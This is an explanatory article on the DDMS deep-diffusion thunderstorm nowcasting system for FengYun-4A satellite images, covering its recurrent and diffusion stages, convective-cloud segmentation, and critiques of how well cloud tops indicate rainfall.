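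ConvLSTM is a convolutional version of the long short-term memory network, an older design with three gates and a separate memory cell. According to Ballas and colleagues, the GRU performs about as well with less memory. Shi and colleagues trained ConvLSTM on radar images from 97 rainy days to predict the next 90 minutes from half an hour of images. They scored it by the critical success index (CSI), which is the number of pixels where rain was both forecast and observed, divided by the number where it was forecast, observed or both. A perfect forecast scores 1. ConvLSTM averaged 0.577, compared with 0.522 for the best version of ROVER, the Observatory's extrapolation method, and 0.286 for a network without convolution.

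The test was easy in two respects. It counted any rain above half a millimeter an hour, so it didn't show whether ConvLSTM could forecast a storm. The training and test sequences also came from the same days. The paper's justification is that a working system could keep learning from the latest data.

*Deep Learning for Precipitation Nowcasting* (Shi, Gao and colleagues, 2017) addressed both weaknesses with 993 rainy days of radar data and thresholds of up to 30 millimeters an hour. It also introduced TrajGRU. A ConvGRU combines each pixel's memory with that of neighbors in the same relative positions across the whole image, but in a rotating storm the air arrives from a different direction at each point. TrajGRU calculates which other positions to draw on for every pixel at every step. The network also receives the coordinates of each pixel.

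The new design helped much less than a change in what the network minimized. These are the average CSI scores for rain of at least 30 millimeters an hour over the next two hours:

| Method | CSI |
|---|---|
| ConvGRU, ordinary errors | 0.071 |
| ROVER (extrapolation, better version) | 0.107 |
| ConvGRU, errors weighted by rain rate | 0.178 |
| TrajGRU, errors weighted by rain rate | 0.186 |

The heaviest rain fell in only 0.42% of the pixels, so a network trained on unweighted errors was penalized little for missing it, and forecast it less well than extrapolation did. Weighting made an error in the heaviest rain count 30 times as much as one in a dry pixel. For light rain, the two versions of ConvGRU scored almost the same, 0.548 and 0.549.

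Weighting would also work in the satellite example. If errors on storm pixels counted more than one and a half times as much as errors on other pixels, the best forecast for the pixel with a 40% chance of a storm would switch from 280 K to 210 K. But there would be more false alarms, because the forecast would include storms that are less likely than not. Dai and his colleagues instead trained their predictor on ordinary absolute error and used the diffusion model to add the missing detail.

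In ConvLSTM, each layer passes its memory cell only to the same layer at the next step, so the bottom layer, which handles fine detail, may lack information the top layer has stored about the overall motion. PredRNN-v2 (Wang et al., 2021) adds a second memory that passes up through all the layers, then from the top layer to the bottom layer at the next step. An extra training term penalizes overlap between the two memories so that one can specialize in rapid changes and the other in slow ones. But the main part of the training objective is squared error, so PredRNN-v2 also tends to average over possible futures. The DDMS team later used it as a baseline.

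## How a diffusion model corrects the forecast

The first forecast tends to leave out storms whose position is uncertain. DDMS restores them with a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to remove noise step by step and can then generate realistic data from pure noise. Many image generators use such a network to make a whole picture. In DDMS it makes only the residual, the difference between the observed image and the first forecast of it. If $\mu$ is the first forecast and $\hat{r}$ the generated residual, the corrected forecast is

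$$\hat{y} = \mu + \hat{r}.$$

The pixel in the earlier example had a 40% chance of a storm top at 210 K and a 60% chance of low cloud at 280 K. The first forecast is 280 K, so the true residual is −70 K if the storm occurs and zero if it doesn't. A second network trained to give one best answer would have the same problem as the first. A well-trained diffusion model instead gives −70 K in about 40% of its runs and zero in the rest, so each run contains either a definite storm or none.

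### Learning to recognize noise

For past weather the team has both the first forecast and the image the satellite later recorded, so it can calculate the true residual $r_0$ by subtraction. The training program then mixes this residual with random noise:

$$r_k = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\; r_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\;\epsilon.$$

Here $k$ is the noise level, and $\epsilon$ is a random number drawn separately for each pixel from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The first square root is the signal factor, and the second is the noise factor. The signal factor falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 over DDMS's 1,000 noise levels.

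Each noise level adds a little more noise to the one before. If each level replaced 1% of the variance with fresh noise, the signal factor would fall to 0.5 after 138 levels and to 0.007 after 1,000. The program can use the formula to compute the result for any level directly, without going through the earlier ones.

For one pixel, let the scaled residual be −0.2. If one unit stands for 100 K, the observed cloud top was 20 K colder than the first forecast. With a signal factor of 0.5, a noise factor of 0.866 and a noise value of 0.5, the noisy pixel is

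$$0.5 \times (-0.2) + 0.866 \times 0.5 = 0.333.$$

The network receives the 0.333, along with the noisy values of the other pixels and the noise level, and has to estimate the noise. If it correctly answers 0.5, simple arithmetic recovers the residual:

$$\frac{0.333 - 0.866 \times 0.5}{0.5} = -0.2.$$

Training repeats this exercise with different weather, noise levels and random numbers, and adjusts the network to reduce the average squared error in its estimate:

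$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(r_k, k)\big\|^2.$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all these cases. A network that always output zero would have a loss of about 1 per pixel, the variance of the noise. To get a lower loss, the network has to learn what real residuals look like. A real residual often contains a compact cold patch where the first forecast missed a storm, whereas noise varies independently from pixel to pixel.

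### From pure noise to a correction

When DDMS makes a real forecast, there is no observed image to subtract, so the program starts from pure noise. For a full map, that is about 15 million random numbers, one for each pixel of the 16 forecast images. The network estimates the noise in them. Subtracting all of the estimated noise at once would work badly, as the table shows for the pixel in the example. The last column assumes that the network's noise estimate is off by only 0.05.

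| Signal factor | Noise factor | Noisy value | Error in the recovered residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.141 | −0.127 | 0.007 |
| 0.80 | 0.600 | 0.140 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 | 0.866 | 0.333 | 0.09 |
| 0.10 | 0.995 | 0.477 | 0.50 |

At a signal factor of 0.1, a small mistake about the noise produces an error of 0.5, or 50 K on this scale, which is more than twice the residual itself. The program therefore removes only a little noise at a time and has the network estimate again. If $\hat\epsilon$ is the current noise estimate, one step from level $k$ to a lower level $j$ is

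$$\hat{r}_0 = \frac{r_k - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}}, \qquad r_j = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_j}\;\hat{r}_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_j}\;\hat\epsilon.$$

The first formula gives a provisional estimate of the clean residual, and the second adds most of the noise back. In the example, a step to a noise level with factors of 0.6 and 0.8 would change the pixel from 0.333 to 0.28.

This version of the procedure, called DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models), can skip levels. According to *Four-hour thunderstorm nowcasting using deep diffusion models of satellite*, DDMS covers its 1,000 levels five at a time, so the network runs 200 times instead of 1,000.

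This process avoids blurring even though the network minimizes squared error, which favors averages. At the highest noise levels, the network's estimate is an average. For the pixel with a 40% chance of a storm, its best initial estimate of the residual is −28 K, or 40% of −70 K. But the program takes only a small step based on that estimate. As the noise declines, the pixel's value comes to fit one outcome better than the other, the network's next estimate shifts toward that outcome, and the next step moves the pixel closer to it. By the end, hardly any noise remains to obscure the outcome, and the residual is close to either −70 K or zero.

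In its usual form, DDIM adds no new randomness after the start, so the starting noise determines the result. For this pixel on its own, with a perfect network and very small steps, any starting value below about −0.25 would end as a storm and any higher value as low cloud. A bell curve has 40% of its area below −0.25, so storms appear in the right proportion. In a real image, the pixels influence each other. The network has learned that very cold pixels occur together, so a whole patch turns into a storm top or none of it does.

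### Why DDMS generates only the residual

The correction stage in DDMS adapts its main idea from the group's earlier work on radar. *DiffCast* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2023) combined a network that makes one forecast of the rain pattern with a diffusion model that generates the residual. Yu Demin, Li Xutao, Ye Yunming and Dai Kuai worked on both systems, and the rest of the *DiffCast* team came from the same Harbin campus and the Shenzhen Meteorological Bureau. The *DiffCast* preprint appeared about four months before the first one on DDMS, and CVPR, a computer vision conference, published the paper in 2024.

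Yu and colleagues argue that a network that makes a single best forecast follows the overall movement well but produces blurry images and badly underestimates heavy rain. They argue that a diffusion model that generates the whole image produces realistic detail but often puts the rain in the wrong place, because too little constrains its output. They therefore use the ordinary network to predict the broad movement and the diffusion model to predict only the remainder.

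In theory, the split should make no difference. Adding a known first forecast to a randomly generated residual only shifts the result, so perfect models of residuals and of whole images would produce the same range of forecasts. The benefit must come from residuals being easier to learn than whole images when data is limited. Over clear ground and in the middle of a large, steady cloud, the first forecast is already nearly right, so the correct residual is close to zero. A diffusion model of whole images would have to generate these areas from noise and could misplace the large cloud.

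Any method that generates one possible future will also misplace some rain. In the one-pixel example, a single run from a perfect diffusion model is wrong 48% of the time, whereas the blurry forecast of low cloud is wrong only 40%. Misplaced rain is therefore not enough to show that a model has too much freedom, because the rain's position may have been hard to predict.

The residual contains systematic errors as well as random ones, because subtraction leaves every kind of error in it. If the first forecast puts a storm 40 kilometers too far west, the residual has a warm patch at the forecast position and a cold patch at the true one. The diffusion model can therefore also correct habitual mistakes of the first network. If that network regularly makes anvils too small, for example, the diffusion model can learn to enlarge them. Some descriptions of DDMS can give the impression that the residual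 is purely random, such as The Standard's, which says that one branch makes deterministic forecasts while another models "stochastic components for calibration".

### Guiding the correction with cloud motion

So far, the denoising network could produce a realistic residual without its having anything to do with today's weather. It needs to know what the clouds are doing, and in DDMS this is the job of the motion encoder. This component condenses the movement of the clouds into a set of features $h$, which the denoising network receives along with the noisy residual. Its estimate of the noise then becomes

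$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(r_k, k, h).$$

The noisy pixel of 0.333 shows why the extra input matters. That value could come from a residual of −0.2 with noise of 0.5, or from a residual of zero with noise of 0.385. Under the bell curve, the second noise value is only about 5% more likely than the first, so the pixel alone barely helps determine whether the first forecast missed a cold cloud. A residual of −0.2 is more plausible if the motion features indicate that a growing storm cluster is heading toward this spot, while zero is more plausible if they indicate a decaying cluster moving away.

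Neighboring pixels also help, but at high noise levels they are just as unclear, so the features have the greatest influence in the early steps. Those steps largely determine where the large patches of cold cloud will be. Later steps mostly settle the edges and small details.

GlobalNet, the corresponding part of DiffCast, takes the first forecast as its input. It passes the predicted rain images through several layers. Each layer shrinks the map, updates a ConvGRU memory and refines the result. This gives the diffusion network information about motion at several scales, from a whole rain band to smaller parts of it. A drawback is that mistakes in the first forecast also affect the correction. If that forecast moves a storm cluster in the wrong direction, the diffusion model receives misleading information about where to add detail.

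DiffCast generates its residuals in segments of several images, each segment conditioned on the previous one. This makes the sequence more consistent but also lets errors accumulate, as in the recurrent network. Segments of five images would shorten the chain for a 20-image forecast from 20 links to four. The diffusion network also receives the number of the segment, because residuals grow with lead time.

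Both systems train their two stages together. The DDMS team adds the first network's absolute error, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$, to the noise loss and gives the latter a weight of 10:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + 10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}}.$$

The two losses measure different things on different scales, so the weight of 10 on the noise loss doesn't mean that the team considered the diffusion model ten times as important. On a scale where one unit is 100 K, an average temperature error of 10 K adds 0.1 to the total. The noise loss starts near 1 but often falls to a few hundredths in a well-trained diffusion model, which a weight of 10 would raise to a few tenths. Without the weight, the noise loss could become too small to have much effect.

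Stages that are trained together can also adapt to each other. If the residual were always zero, the noisy value would be pure noise, and the second network could calculate the noise exactly. The noise loss is therefore low when the first forecast leaves a residual that is small or easy to predict from the motion features. If training also adjusts the first network to reduce this loss, that network learns to leave errors that the second can correct. Yu and colleagues say they chose joint training for DiffCast so that its two parts could interact.

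### Weaker corrections at longer lead times

In the supplement to the June 2025 version of *Four-hour thunderstorm nowcasting using deep diffusion models of satellite*, Dai and his colleagues add a further adjustment. They multiply the generated residual by a weight $c$ that gets smaller at longer lead times:

$$\hat{y}_i = \mu_i + c_i\,\hat{r}_i.$$

The weight is 100% for the first of the 16 images and falls to 60% for the last, four hours ahead. The CSI rose in seven of the eight months the team tested. The adjusted forecasts also had fewer false alarms, but they missed more storms.

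For the pixel with a 40% chance of a storm, a run that generates a storm has a residual of −70 K. Adding the full residual lowers the forecast from 280 K to 210 K, the temperature of a cloud top about 14 kilometers high. Adding 60% of it lowers the forecast to 238 K, the temperature of a cloud top about 9.5 kilometers high, and reduces the average absolute error over many cases from 33.6 K to 31.4 K. With no correction the error would be 28 K, so by this measure any generated detail makes the forecast worse. But the uncorrected forecast never contains the storm, which is what DDMS is meant to find.

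The weights therefore bring back part of the blur. Weak storms can disappear from the map of storm clouds, which is why both false alarms and detections decline.

The rise in CSI also gives an idea of how unreliable the removed storms were. Dropping a group of storm pixels from a forecast raises the CSI only if the share $p$ of them that was correct satisfies

$$p < \frac{\text{CSI}}{1+\text{CSI}}.$$

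If the CSI is 0.4, probably fewer than 29% of the dropped pixels, which depended on the full strength of the correction, were correct. This figure is approximate because the weights can also preserve some storm pixels that a warm residual would have erased, but detections and false alarms both fell, which suggests that the weights removed more storm pixels than they preserved.

This has two possible causes. The diffusion model may have generated about the right number of storms but put many of them in the wrong place, which would be hard to fix because storms are unpredictable after several hours. Or it may have generated too many storms, or storms that were too cold, which better training could correct. Reducing the residual helps in both cases, so the improvement doesn't show which was the cause. Comparing the total area of forecast and observed storms at each lead time would help distinguish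 them.

The improvement was unlikely to be luck. If the weights made no difference, the score would rise in at least seven of eight months about 4% of the time, assuming the months were independent. The size of the gain is less certain if the team chose the 60% by comparing scores in the same months. A forecaster should treat an individual small storm in the four-hour image as one possibility among several, even if it looks as sharp as a storm in the 15-minute image.

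### Many forecasts from the same clouds

If DDMS starts from different noise, it produces a different forecast from the same eight satellite images. One run might put a storm over a certain town, while the next puts it 50 kilometers away or leaves it out. Meteorologists call a set of such forecasts an ensemble, and they can use it to estimate the probability of a storm. In the one-pixel example, about eight of 20 runs would contain a storm, give or take two, which suggests a risk of around 40%. A probability would often be more useful than a single map, because an airport and an outdoor concert may need to act at different levels of risk.

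But the June 2025 version scores only single forecasts, so it provides no evidence that the spread among runs is realistic. To test this, the team could collect all the cases in which 40% of the runs had a storm at a given place and check whether a storm occurred in about 40% of them. Meteorologists call a forecast that passes this test calibrated. When The Standard uses "calibration" for the diffusion stage, it must mean correction, since single forecasts can't establish calibration in this sense.

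An ensemble could also improve the CSI. If 100 pixels each have a 40% chance of a storm, a single run of a perfectly calibrated model would, on average, mark 40 of them and get 16 right, with 24 false alarms and 24 misses, for a CSI of 0.25. An ensemble would show the 40% risk at all 100 pixels. A forecaster who marked them all would get 40 right, with 60 false alarms, for a CSI of 0.4. Real forecasts mix high and low risks, but a single run still doesn't show how likely a storm is at each pixel. The published scores may therefore understate what the trained network can do, though marking more pixels also means more false alarms.

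Each run of a diffusion model produces a distinct possible future, so a program can look for storms in every run and then combine the results to calculate probabilities. Averaging the images instead would blur the storms again.

### Clouds do not diffuse in this way

Dai and his colleagues also give a physical reason for their choice of method, saying that the random motion of clouds can be regarded as a physical diffusion process. They call this a novel perspective. Meteorological Technology International repeats the idea, writing that the model simulates random trends in the evolution of convective clouds "as a physical diffusion process". The 1,000 noise levels don't represent anything happening in the atmosphere, though these descriptions suggest that they do.

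In physics, diffusion is the spreading of something like heat or smoke from places where there is more of it to places where there is less. If $C$ is the concentration and $D$ sets the rate of spreading, then

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial t} = D\,\nabla^2 C.$$

In physical diffusion, each point exchanges material with its neighbors, and differences even out over time. DDMS instead adds an independent random number to each pixel. This noising would turn a perfectly even field into static, while physical diffusion would leave it unchanged. The noise level doesn't represent time either, since during training the program can add the same amount of noise to the residual for 15 minutes ahead as to the one for four hours ahead.

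Physical diffusion is also a poor description of a growing thunderstorm. It would gradually warm a cold cloud top toward the temperature of its surroundings, while convection creates new cold tops. Turbulent winds mix the edges of clouds randomly enough that meteorologists sometimes describe the mixing with a diffusion equation, but the noising formula doesn't depend on the wind, the turbulence or any other property of the air.

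The diffusion in a diffusion model is connected to physical diffusion through mathematics. As the noise level rises, the value of one pixel takes a random walk, like a grain of pollen jostled by water molecules, but it moves along a scale of temperature differences rather than across a map. The same mathematics works for photographs of cats, in which nothing physical diffuses, and Meteorological Technology International mentions that diffusion models proved successful in image generation.

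DDMS therefore doesn't depend on the analogy. If the claim about clouds is wrong, the noise loss, the 200 steps and the forecasts stay the same. The reasoning behind DiffCast is more convincing, namely that the broad movement of rain systems is fairly predictable, while their local growth and decay are much less so. That is a good reason to make a first forecast and then generate what is missing, but it applies equally well to other kinds of generator. Generative adversarial networks, for example, train a generator against a second network that tries to detect its output. Yu and colleagues prefer diffusion because adversarial training is less stable and can lead to mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of output.

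DDMS does not enforce physical laws such as the conservation of energy or water, and nothing in the denoising prevents it from generating a storm top in air too dry to form one. It avoids such errors only to the extent that it has learned from past images which cloud patterns tend to follow others.

### Training cost and run time

Training took about 30 days on eight A6000 professional graphics cards with 48 gigabytes of memory each, or 5,760 card-hours. At an illustrative rental price of one dollar per card-hour, a training run would cost less than $6,000, which most university groups can afford. At their maximum power of 300 watts each, the cards would use about 1,700 kilowatt-hours. These figures exclude failed attempts and experiments with other designs, which often take more computing than the final run.

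The earlier version of the preprint gives a run time of eight minutes per forecast. If nearly all of that goes to the 200 denoising steps, each takes about 2.4 seconds, and going through all 1,000 noise levels would take 40 minutes. An eight-minute run finishes before the next satellite image arrives, but it takes up more than half of the first 15-minute interval, not counting the time needed to receive and process the satellite data. The first forecast image is therefore nearly out of date when it appears, though the delay matters little for the images several hours ahead.

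Making an ensemble of 20 forecasts would be harder, because running them one after another on the same machine would take two hours and 40 minutes, most of the four-hour forecast period. A weather service would have to run them side by side on 20 similar machines or use fewer denoising steps. Faster cards would also help.

The team released the trained network on November 19, 2025. Its entry on the open repository Zenodo, which has the same title as the PNAS paper, includes a link to the source code. The file is 349.4 megabytes, enough for about 87 million weights at the usual four bytes each. With an archive of FengYun-4A images, other researchers could run the network repeatedly on the same past storms to check whether its probabilities are reliable.

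## How storm clouds are identified, and what they say about rain

DDMS generates images that contain only temperatures, but a forecaster needs to know which cold patches are storms. The last stage of the system therefore marks every pixel in the 16 predicted images as convective cloud or not.

### The 210 K rule

The easiest way to do this is with a fixed temperature limit. Under the simple rule in *Four-hour thunderstorm nowcasting using deep diffusion models of satellite*, a pixel counts as convective if its brightness temperature is below 210 K:

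$$m = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } T_b < 210\ \text{K}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

On a typical summer day, this corresponds to a cloud top about 14 kilometers high. The rule is fast and easy to check, but it misses some storms and labels some other clouds as storms.

Young storms are too warm for the rule to detect. A cloud top rising at five meters per second takes 33 minutes to get from 4 to 14 kilometers, which is at least half the life of an ordinary cell, so the rule detects the cell late, if at all. Other storms never get cold enough. In the standard atmosphere, a widely used average for middle latitudes, the tropopause is at 11 kilometers and about 217 K, so the rule would miss a storm that spread out there. A very strong updraft can push a bulge of cloud, called an overshooting top, above that level. *Breaking the Statistical Similarity Trap in Extreme Convection Detection*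 (2025) describes these tops as exceptionally cold, but most storm pixels don't contain one.

The opposite mistake comes from high, shallow sheets of ice cloud with no storm beneath them. These sheets must be nearly opaque to cause it, because a more transparent sheet would let through too much warm radiation from the ground. A cloud at 200 K above ground at 300 K appears colder than 210 K only if it lets through less than about 5% of the ground's radiation. The anvil left over from a storm can be that opaque if it is a couple of kilometers thick.

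Other researchers use different limits, depending on what they want to find. *Dry-to-Wet Soil Gradients Enhance Convection and Rainfall over Subtropical South America* (2023) looks for storms early in their growth, no more than 20 kilometers across. In *MAGPIE-Net*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) present an AI system that uses FengYun-4A images to warn of heavy rain, and they look for even younger clouds. The heights below assume the same summer day as before.

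| Method | Colder than | Height of the cloud top | Required cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 210 K | 14 km | None |
| *Dry-to-Wet Soil Gradients* | 235 K | 10 km | More than 10 K per hour |
| Lin and colleagues | 273 K | 4 km | At least 4 K in each of two 15-minute intervals |

A warmer limit catches storms earlier but also lets in many harmless clouds, so both of the warmer rules also require cooling. But a pixel also gets colder when an old cloud drifts over it, so Lin and colleagues estimate how the clouds are moving and measure the cooling along their path.

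Lin and colleagues also compare two channels to exclude thin ice cloud. Thin ice cloud absorbs more radiation at 12 micrometers than at 10.7, so it looks colder at the longer wavelength, whereas thick cloud looks almost the same at both. They reject a pixel if it is at least 3 K colder at 12 micrometers. DDMS can't make this check because it uses a single channel.

### Learning from hand-marked clouds

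Dai and his colleagues replaced the fixed limit with a U-Net, a neural network that labels every pixel of an image. Researchers in Germany designed the first U-Net in 2015 to outline cells and other structures in microscope images. Like the predictor in DDMS, a U-Net has an encoder, a decoder and skip connections. Meteorological Technology International also reports that DDMS locates convective clouds with a segmentation model, the general term for such a network.

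Unlike a temperature limit, a U-Net can use the area around a pixel to classify it. In the standard design, the encoder halves the resolution four times, so a filter three positions wide on the coarsest map covers 48 pixels of the original image, or about 190 kilometers. A pixel at 225 K may lie in the middle of a small round cloud with sharp edges, which is probably a storm, or in a long smooth streak of ice cloud, which probably isn't. The 210 K rule rejects both, but a U-Net can learn to accept the round cloud and reject the streak.

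For each pixel, a network of this kind usually calculates a probability $p$ that the cloud is convective. If $y$ is 1 for a pixel that a person has marked as convective and 0 for any other, the usual training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,y\ln p - (1-y)\ln(1-p).$$

For a marked pixel, the penalty is 0.11 if the network gives a probability of 90%, and 2.3 if it gives 10%. Training adjusts the filters until such confident mistakes become rare. The final map shows the pixels whose probability exceeds a cutoff, often 50%.

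The quality of its labels limits how accurate the network can be. The DDMS team and experts at the National Satellite Meteorological Center marked the convective clouds by hand. *Breaking the Statistical Similarity Trap in Extreme Convection Detection* cites other work on FengYun-4A images in which segmentation also detected convection better than temperature limits did.

Labels can also come from radar. *Can we integrate spatial verification methods into neural-network loss functions* (2022) describes a U-Net that receives images in seven channels from Japan's Himawari-8 satellite, taken at three times, and predicts where convection will be an hour later. An algorithm creates the labels by finding storms in radar data. Radar detects the rain inside a cloud, so these labels can separate a storm from the anvil around it. But there are no labels for places more than 100 kilometers from the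 nearest radar, including most of the open sea.

Experts can label clouds anywhere in the satellite's view, including clouds that have not yet produced rain. But if they work from satellite images alone, their labels add judgment but no measurements from below the cloud top. According to *Tools for Extracting Spatio-Temporal Patterns in Meteorological Image Sequences* (2022), convective clouds stand out because they are bright, cold, bubbling at the top and getting colder. The infrared channel doesn't show brightness, which is visible only in reflected sunlight, and much of the bubbling is too small for pixels four kilometers wide.

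Two experts can easily outline the same storm differently, so Dai and his colleagues set out 12 rules for marking clouds. Anyone writing such rules must decide how much of an anvil belongs to a storm and how small a cloud can be and still count, and these decisions greatly affect the results. If one expert draws a round storm 10 pixels wide and another draws it 12 pixels wide, their outlines contain 79 and 113 pixels and share only about 69% of the total area they cover. For a storm five pixels wide, the same one-pixel difference on each side reduces the overlap to 51%.

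The eleventh rule concerns the Tibetan Plateau, where small summer clouds are among the cases the team calls difficult. The ground there is about 4.5 kilometers above sea level on average. A cloud top at 7 kilometers, which would have a temperature of about 255 K in the earlier table, belongs to a deep cloud over the lowlands but is only 2.5 kilometers above the plateau. The same temperature therefore indicates a much shallower cloud over the plateau. Many of the clouds there are also too small to fill a pixel. This exception is significant because the plateau covers about 2.5 million square kilometers, equal to an eighth of the stated forecast area.

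A detector that considers shape is also useful at longer lead times, when DDMS makes weaker corrections. In the earlier example, a storm top of 210 K became 238 K in the four-hour image, so the 210 K rule would drop that storm from the map. A U-Net might still recognize it, although predicted images look somewhat different from real ones.

### A map of clouds without rainfall

The result is a yes-or-no map of convective cloud for every 15 minutes of the next four hours. The maps don't forecast hail, wind or lightning. They also don't show rainfall amounts, so a storm that drops 20 millimeters of rain in an hour can look exactly like one that drops 90 on them.

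Public descriptions of DDMS often claim more than its forecasts support. HKUST announced that the system can predict dangerous storms "including Black Rainstorms, thunderstorms and extreme heavy rainfall". Hong Kong's black rainstorm warning, the highest of three levels, is for rain of more than 70 millimeters an hour, but DDMS does not forecast rainfall in millimeters. At most, it may show in advance the convective clouds that usually produce black rainstorms.

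Phoenix TV (凤凰卫视, 2026) credited the system with making rainstorm warnings more accurate in the headline *极端天气可提前四小时预警，AI学习卫星数据，提升暴雨预警准确率*. In the accompanying text, it reported that DDMS gives warnings four hours earlier than traditional forecasts, which confuses the lead time with the improvement. If an existing forecast already reaches two hours ahead, a four-hour forecast is only two hours earlier.

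Xinhua described the convection model that China released in October 2026 more carefully, reporting that it predicts cloud images and identifies "potential severe convection areas". This is close to what a cloud map can show, although a map that doesn't grade storms can't distinguish severe ones from the rest.

### The Hong Kong Observatory's objection

On March 26, 2026, two months after HKUST's announcement, the Hong Kong Observatory published an article in which Lee and colleagues are skeptical of this approach. They don't name DDMS, but refer to the many models from universities and research teams that use satellite images to forecast rain over a region or the whole world.

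Their main argument is that satellites observe only the top layer of a cloud, where they measure reflected sunlight and temperature, so they can't directly measure the rain below. Whether a cloud produces rain depends on the whole cloud's structure and many other factors. Lee and colleagues add that convective clouds differ considerably from the rain on the ground in location, intensity and timing. In their experience, how the clouds evolved often had no "necessary correlation" with the actual rainfall.

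They also object that satellite images are coarser than radar images, which makes severe convection and rainstorms hard to capture. Hong Kong is especially difficult because it is small and hilly, its rainfall can vary greatly over short distances and times, and its storms develop in a highly random way. Each pixel of a FengYun-4A image covers about 19 square kilometers, so the whole territory takes up fewer than 60 pixels.

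Lee and colleagues conclude that models trained only on satellite images face "significant technical limitations" in forecasting rainstorms. They write that such models can't forecast rainfall directly and that there is "still a long way to go" before the models can give early warnings of severe convective weather.

The point about rainfall clearly applies to DDMS, whose training data include no rainfall data. The conclusion about early warnings is harder to accept because the article gives no numbers to support it. A forecaster could issue a useful thunderstorm warning without knowing how much rain will fall. The article also recommends the Observatory's own rival approach, although the Observatory's long experience with radar and satellite forecasts makes its criticism more credible.

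### How well cloud tops indicate rain

Cold clouds and heavy rain can occur in different places, partly because wind that changes with height carries the anvil away from the rain. If the wind at cloud-top level blows 15 meters per second faster than the storm moves, it carries ice 54 kilometers downwind in an hour, or about 13 pixels. The cold area also grows, while the rain area may not. In the earlier example of a spreading anvil, the cold patch grew from 20 pixels to more than 400. If heavy rain still fell from only the original 20, no more than one cold pixel in 20 would have heavy rain beneath it.

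Clouds with relatively warm tops can also produce heavy rain, when droplets merge into raindrops without freezing. Lin and colleagues say the satellite can't resolve this process or the moist air that flows together near the ground. They also cite an earlier analysis, which several of them worked on, that found substantial differences across China between the area covered by cold convective clouds and the area of rain at the surface.

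But the same researchers show that FengYun-4A images contain a good deal of information about heavy rain. Their network, MAGPIE-Net, uses the last four images in eight infrared channels to estimate the chance of heavy rain near each weather station in central and eastern China. They trained it on rain gauge records from 2018 to 2021. In the main test, an event counts if any gauge within 40 kilometers of a station records at least 20 millimeters in an hour. From May to September 2023, the network's CSI was 0.371 for the first hour ahead, 0.304 for the second and 0.238 for the third.

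It detected 65.1% of heavy-rain episodes, with an average warning time of 64.6 minutes before the hourly total reached 20 millimeters. When less than a millimeter of rain had fallen nearby in the hour before an episode's first heavy-rain hour, it detected 51.9%, with an average warning of 38.5 minutes. These averages count every missed episode as zero, so the average warning for the episodes it detected in this dry group was about 74 minutes. Given these detection rates, cloud tops must have some connection with rain on the ground.

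The network was much worse at locating the rain precisely. Lin and colleagues give a full breakdown for a slightly simpler version, which uses ordinary interpolation to get from the image grid to the stations. These are its average CSI scores over the three hours:

| Distance from the station | At least 20 mm in an hour | More than 50 mm in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Within 40 km | 0.287 | 0.123 |
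| Within 20 km | 0.180 | 0.070 |
| Within 10 km | 0.109 | 0.029 |

The full network scored higher in all six categories, but only by about 0.01 on average. Rarer events usually have lower CSI scores with any instrument, so the decline isn't entirely due to the satellite. Still, a score of 0.029 means about 34 of every 35 forecast or observed events were false alarms or misses. Rain of this kind is closer to a black rainstorm. A distance of 10 kilometers is reasonable for a city the size of Hong Kong.

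MAGPIE-Net's forecast for Typhoon Doksuri shows one way these errors arise. As the typhoon came ashore in Fujian on July 28, 2023, the model correctly followed the spread of heavy rain along the coast, but some of its false alarms lay under the typhoon's broad cloud shield, outside the strongest bands of rain. HKUST's main example for DDMS is a storm near Beijing a day later, influenced by the same typhoon. A map could show the convective cloud in such a storm correctly and still include large areas without heavy rain.

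MAGPIE-Net forecasts from satellite images alone, but its training also included rain gauge readings, which indicated which clouds produced rain. DDMS, by contrast, learned how clouds change and which clouds experts call convective. MAGPIE-Net therefore doesn't refute the Observatory's criticism, which is about models trained only on satellite images. A general criticism of forecasting rain from satellites would be much weaker.

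### Adding radar

In January, before the Observatory's article appeared, HKUST argued that satellites detect convection earlier than radar does. MAGPIE-Net's results before substantial rain had fallen support this. So do several studies that Lin and colleagues cite, in which satellites detected growing storms about 30 minutes to an hour before radar did. But detecting a cloud early doesn't show how much rain it will bring, so HKUST's argument doesn't answer the Observatory's main objection.

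Dai and his colleagues propose adding radar data to DDMS, which could provide more information about rain. Radar could be an additional input, showing where rain is already falling inside the clouds. This would help most in the first hour or two of the forecast, and only where there is radar coverage. The network could also be trained to predict radar echoes from rain instead of cloud-top temperatures. Its forecasts could then cover places without radar, because radar would be needed only for training, as rain gauges are for MAGPIE-Net.

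The Observatory has already trained a network to estimate radar reflectivity, the strength of the radar echo, from several visible and infrared satellite channels, using past satellite and radar images of the same weather. Several channels help because clouds that look alike in one may differ in another. The network can produce estimated radar images for the open sea. The Observatory used these images to train two forecasting models, which now supply products for up to eight hours ahead.

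Reflectivity is more useful than cloud-top temperature because meteorologists can convert it into an approximate rain rate. A common formula is

$$Z = 200\,R^{1.6},$$

where $R$ is the rain rate in millimeters per hour and $Z$ the reflectivity before conversion to the decibel scale, dBZ. An echo of 40 dBZ corresponds to about 12 millimeters an hour and one of 50 dBZ to about 49. An error of only 5 dBZ therefore changes the estimated rain rate by a factor of two.

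Such errors are likely when the radar echo is itself estimated from cloud tops. If two storms look the same in every channel, the network has to give them the same reflectivity, even if one is producing twice as much rain. The visible channels also provide no data at night. Because the forecasting models learn from estimated radar images, they can learn the errors in those images too. The Observatory's method improves estimates of rain from clouds but does not eliminate these errors.

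DDMS couldn't use this method as a final step without changes, because the Observatory's network needs several channels to estimate radar reflectivity and DDMS predicts only one. The team would have to train DDMS to predict more channels, or train a new network to estimate reflectivity from the 10.8-micrometer images alone. The new network would probably be less accurate.

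## How accurate the forecasts are

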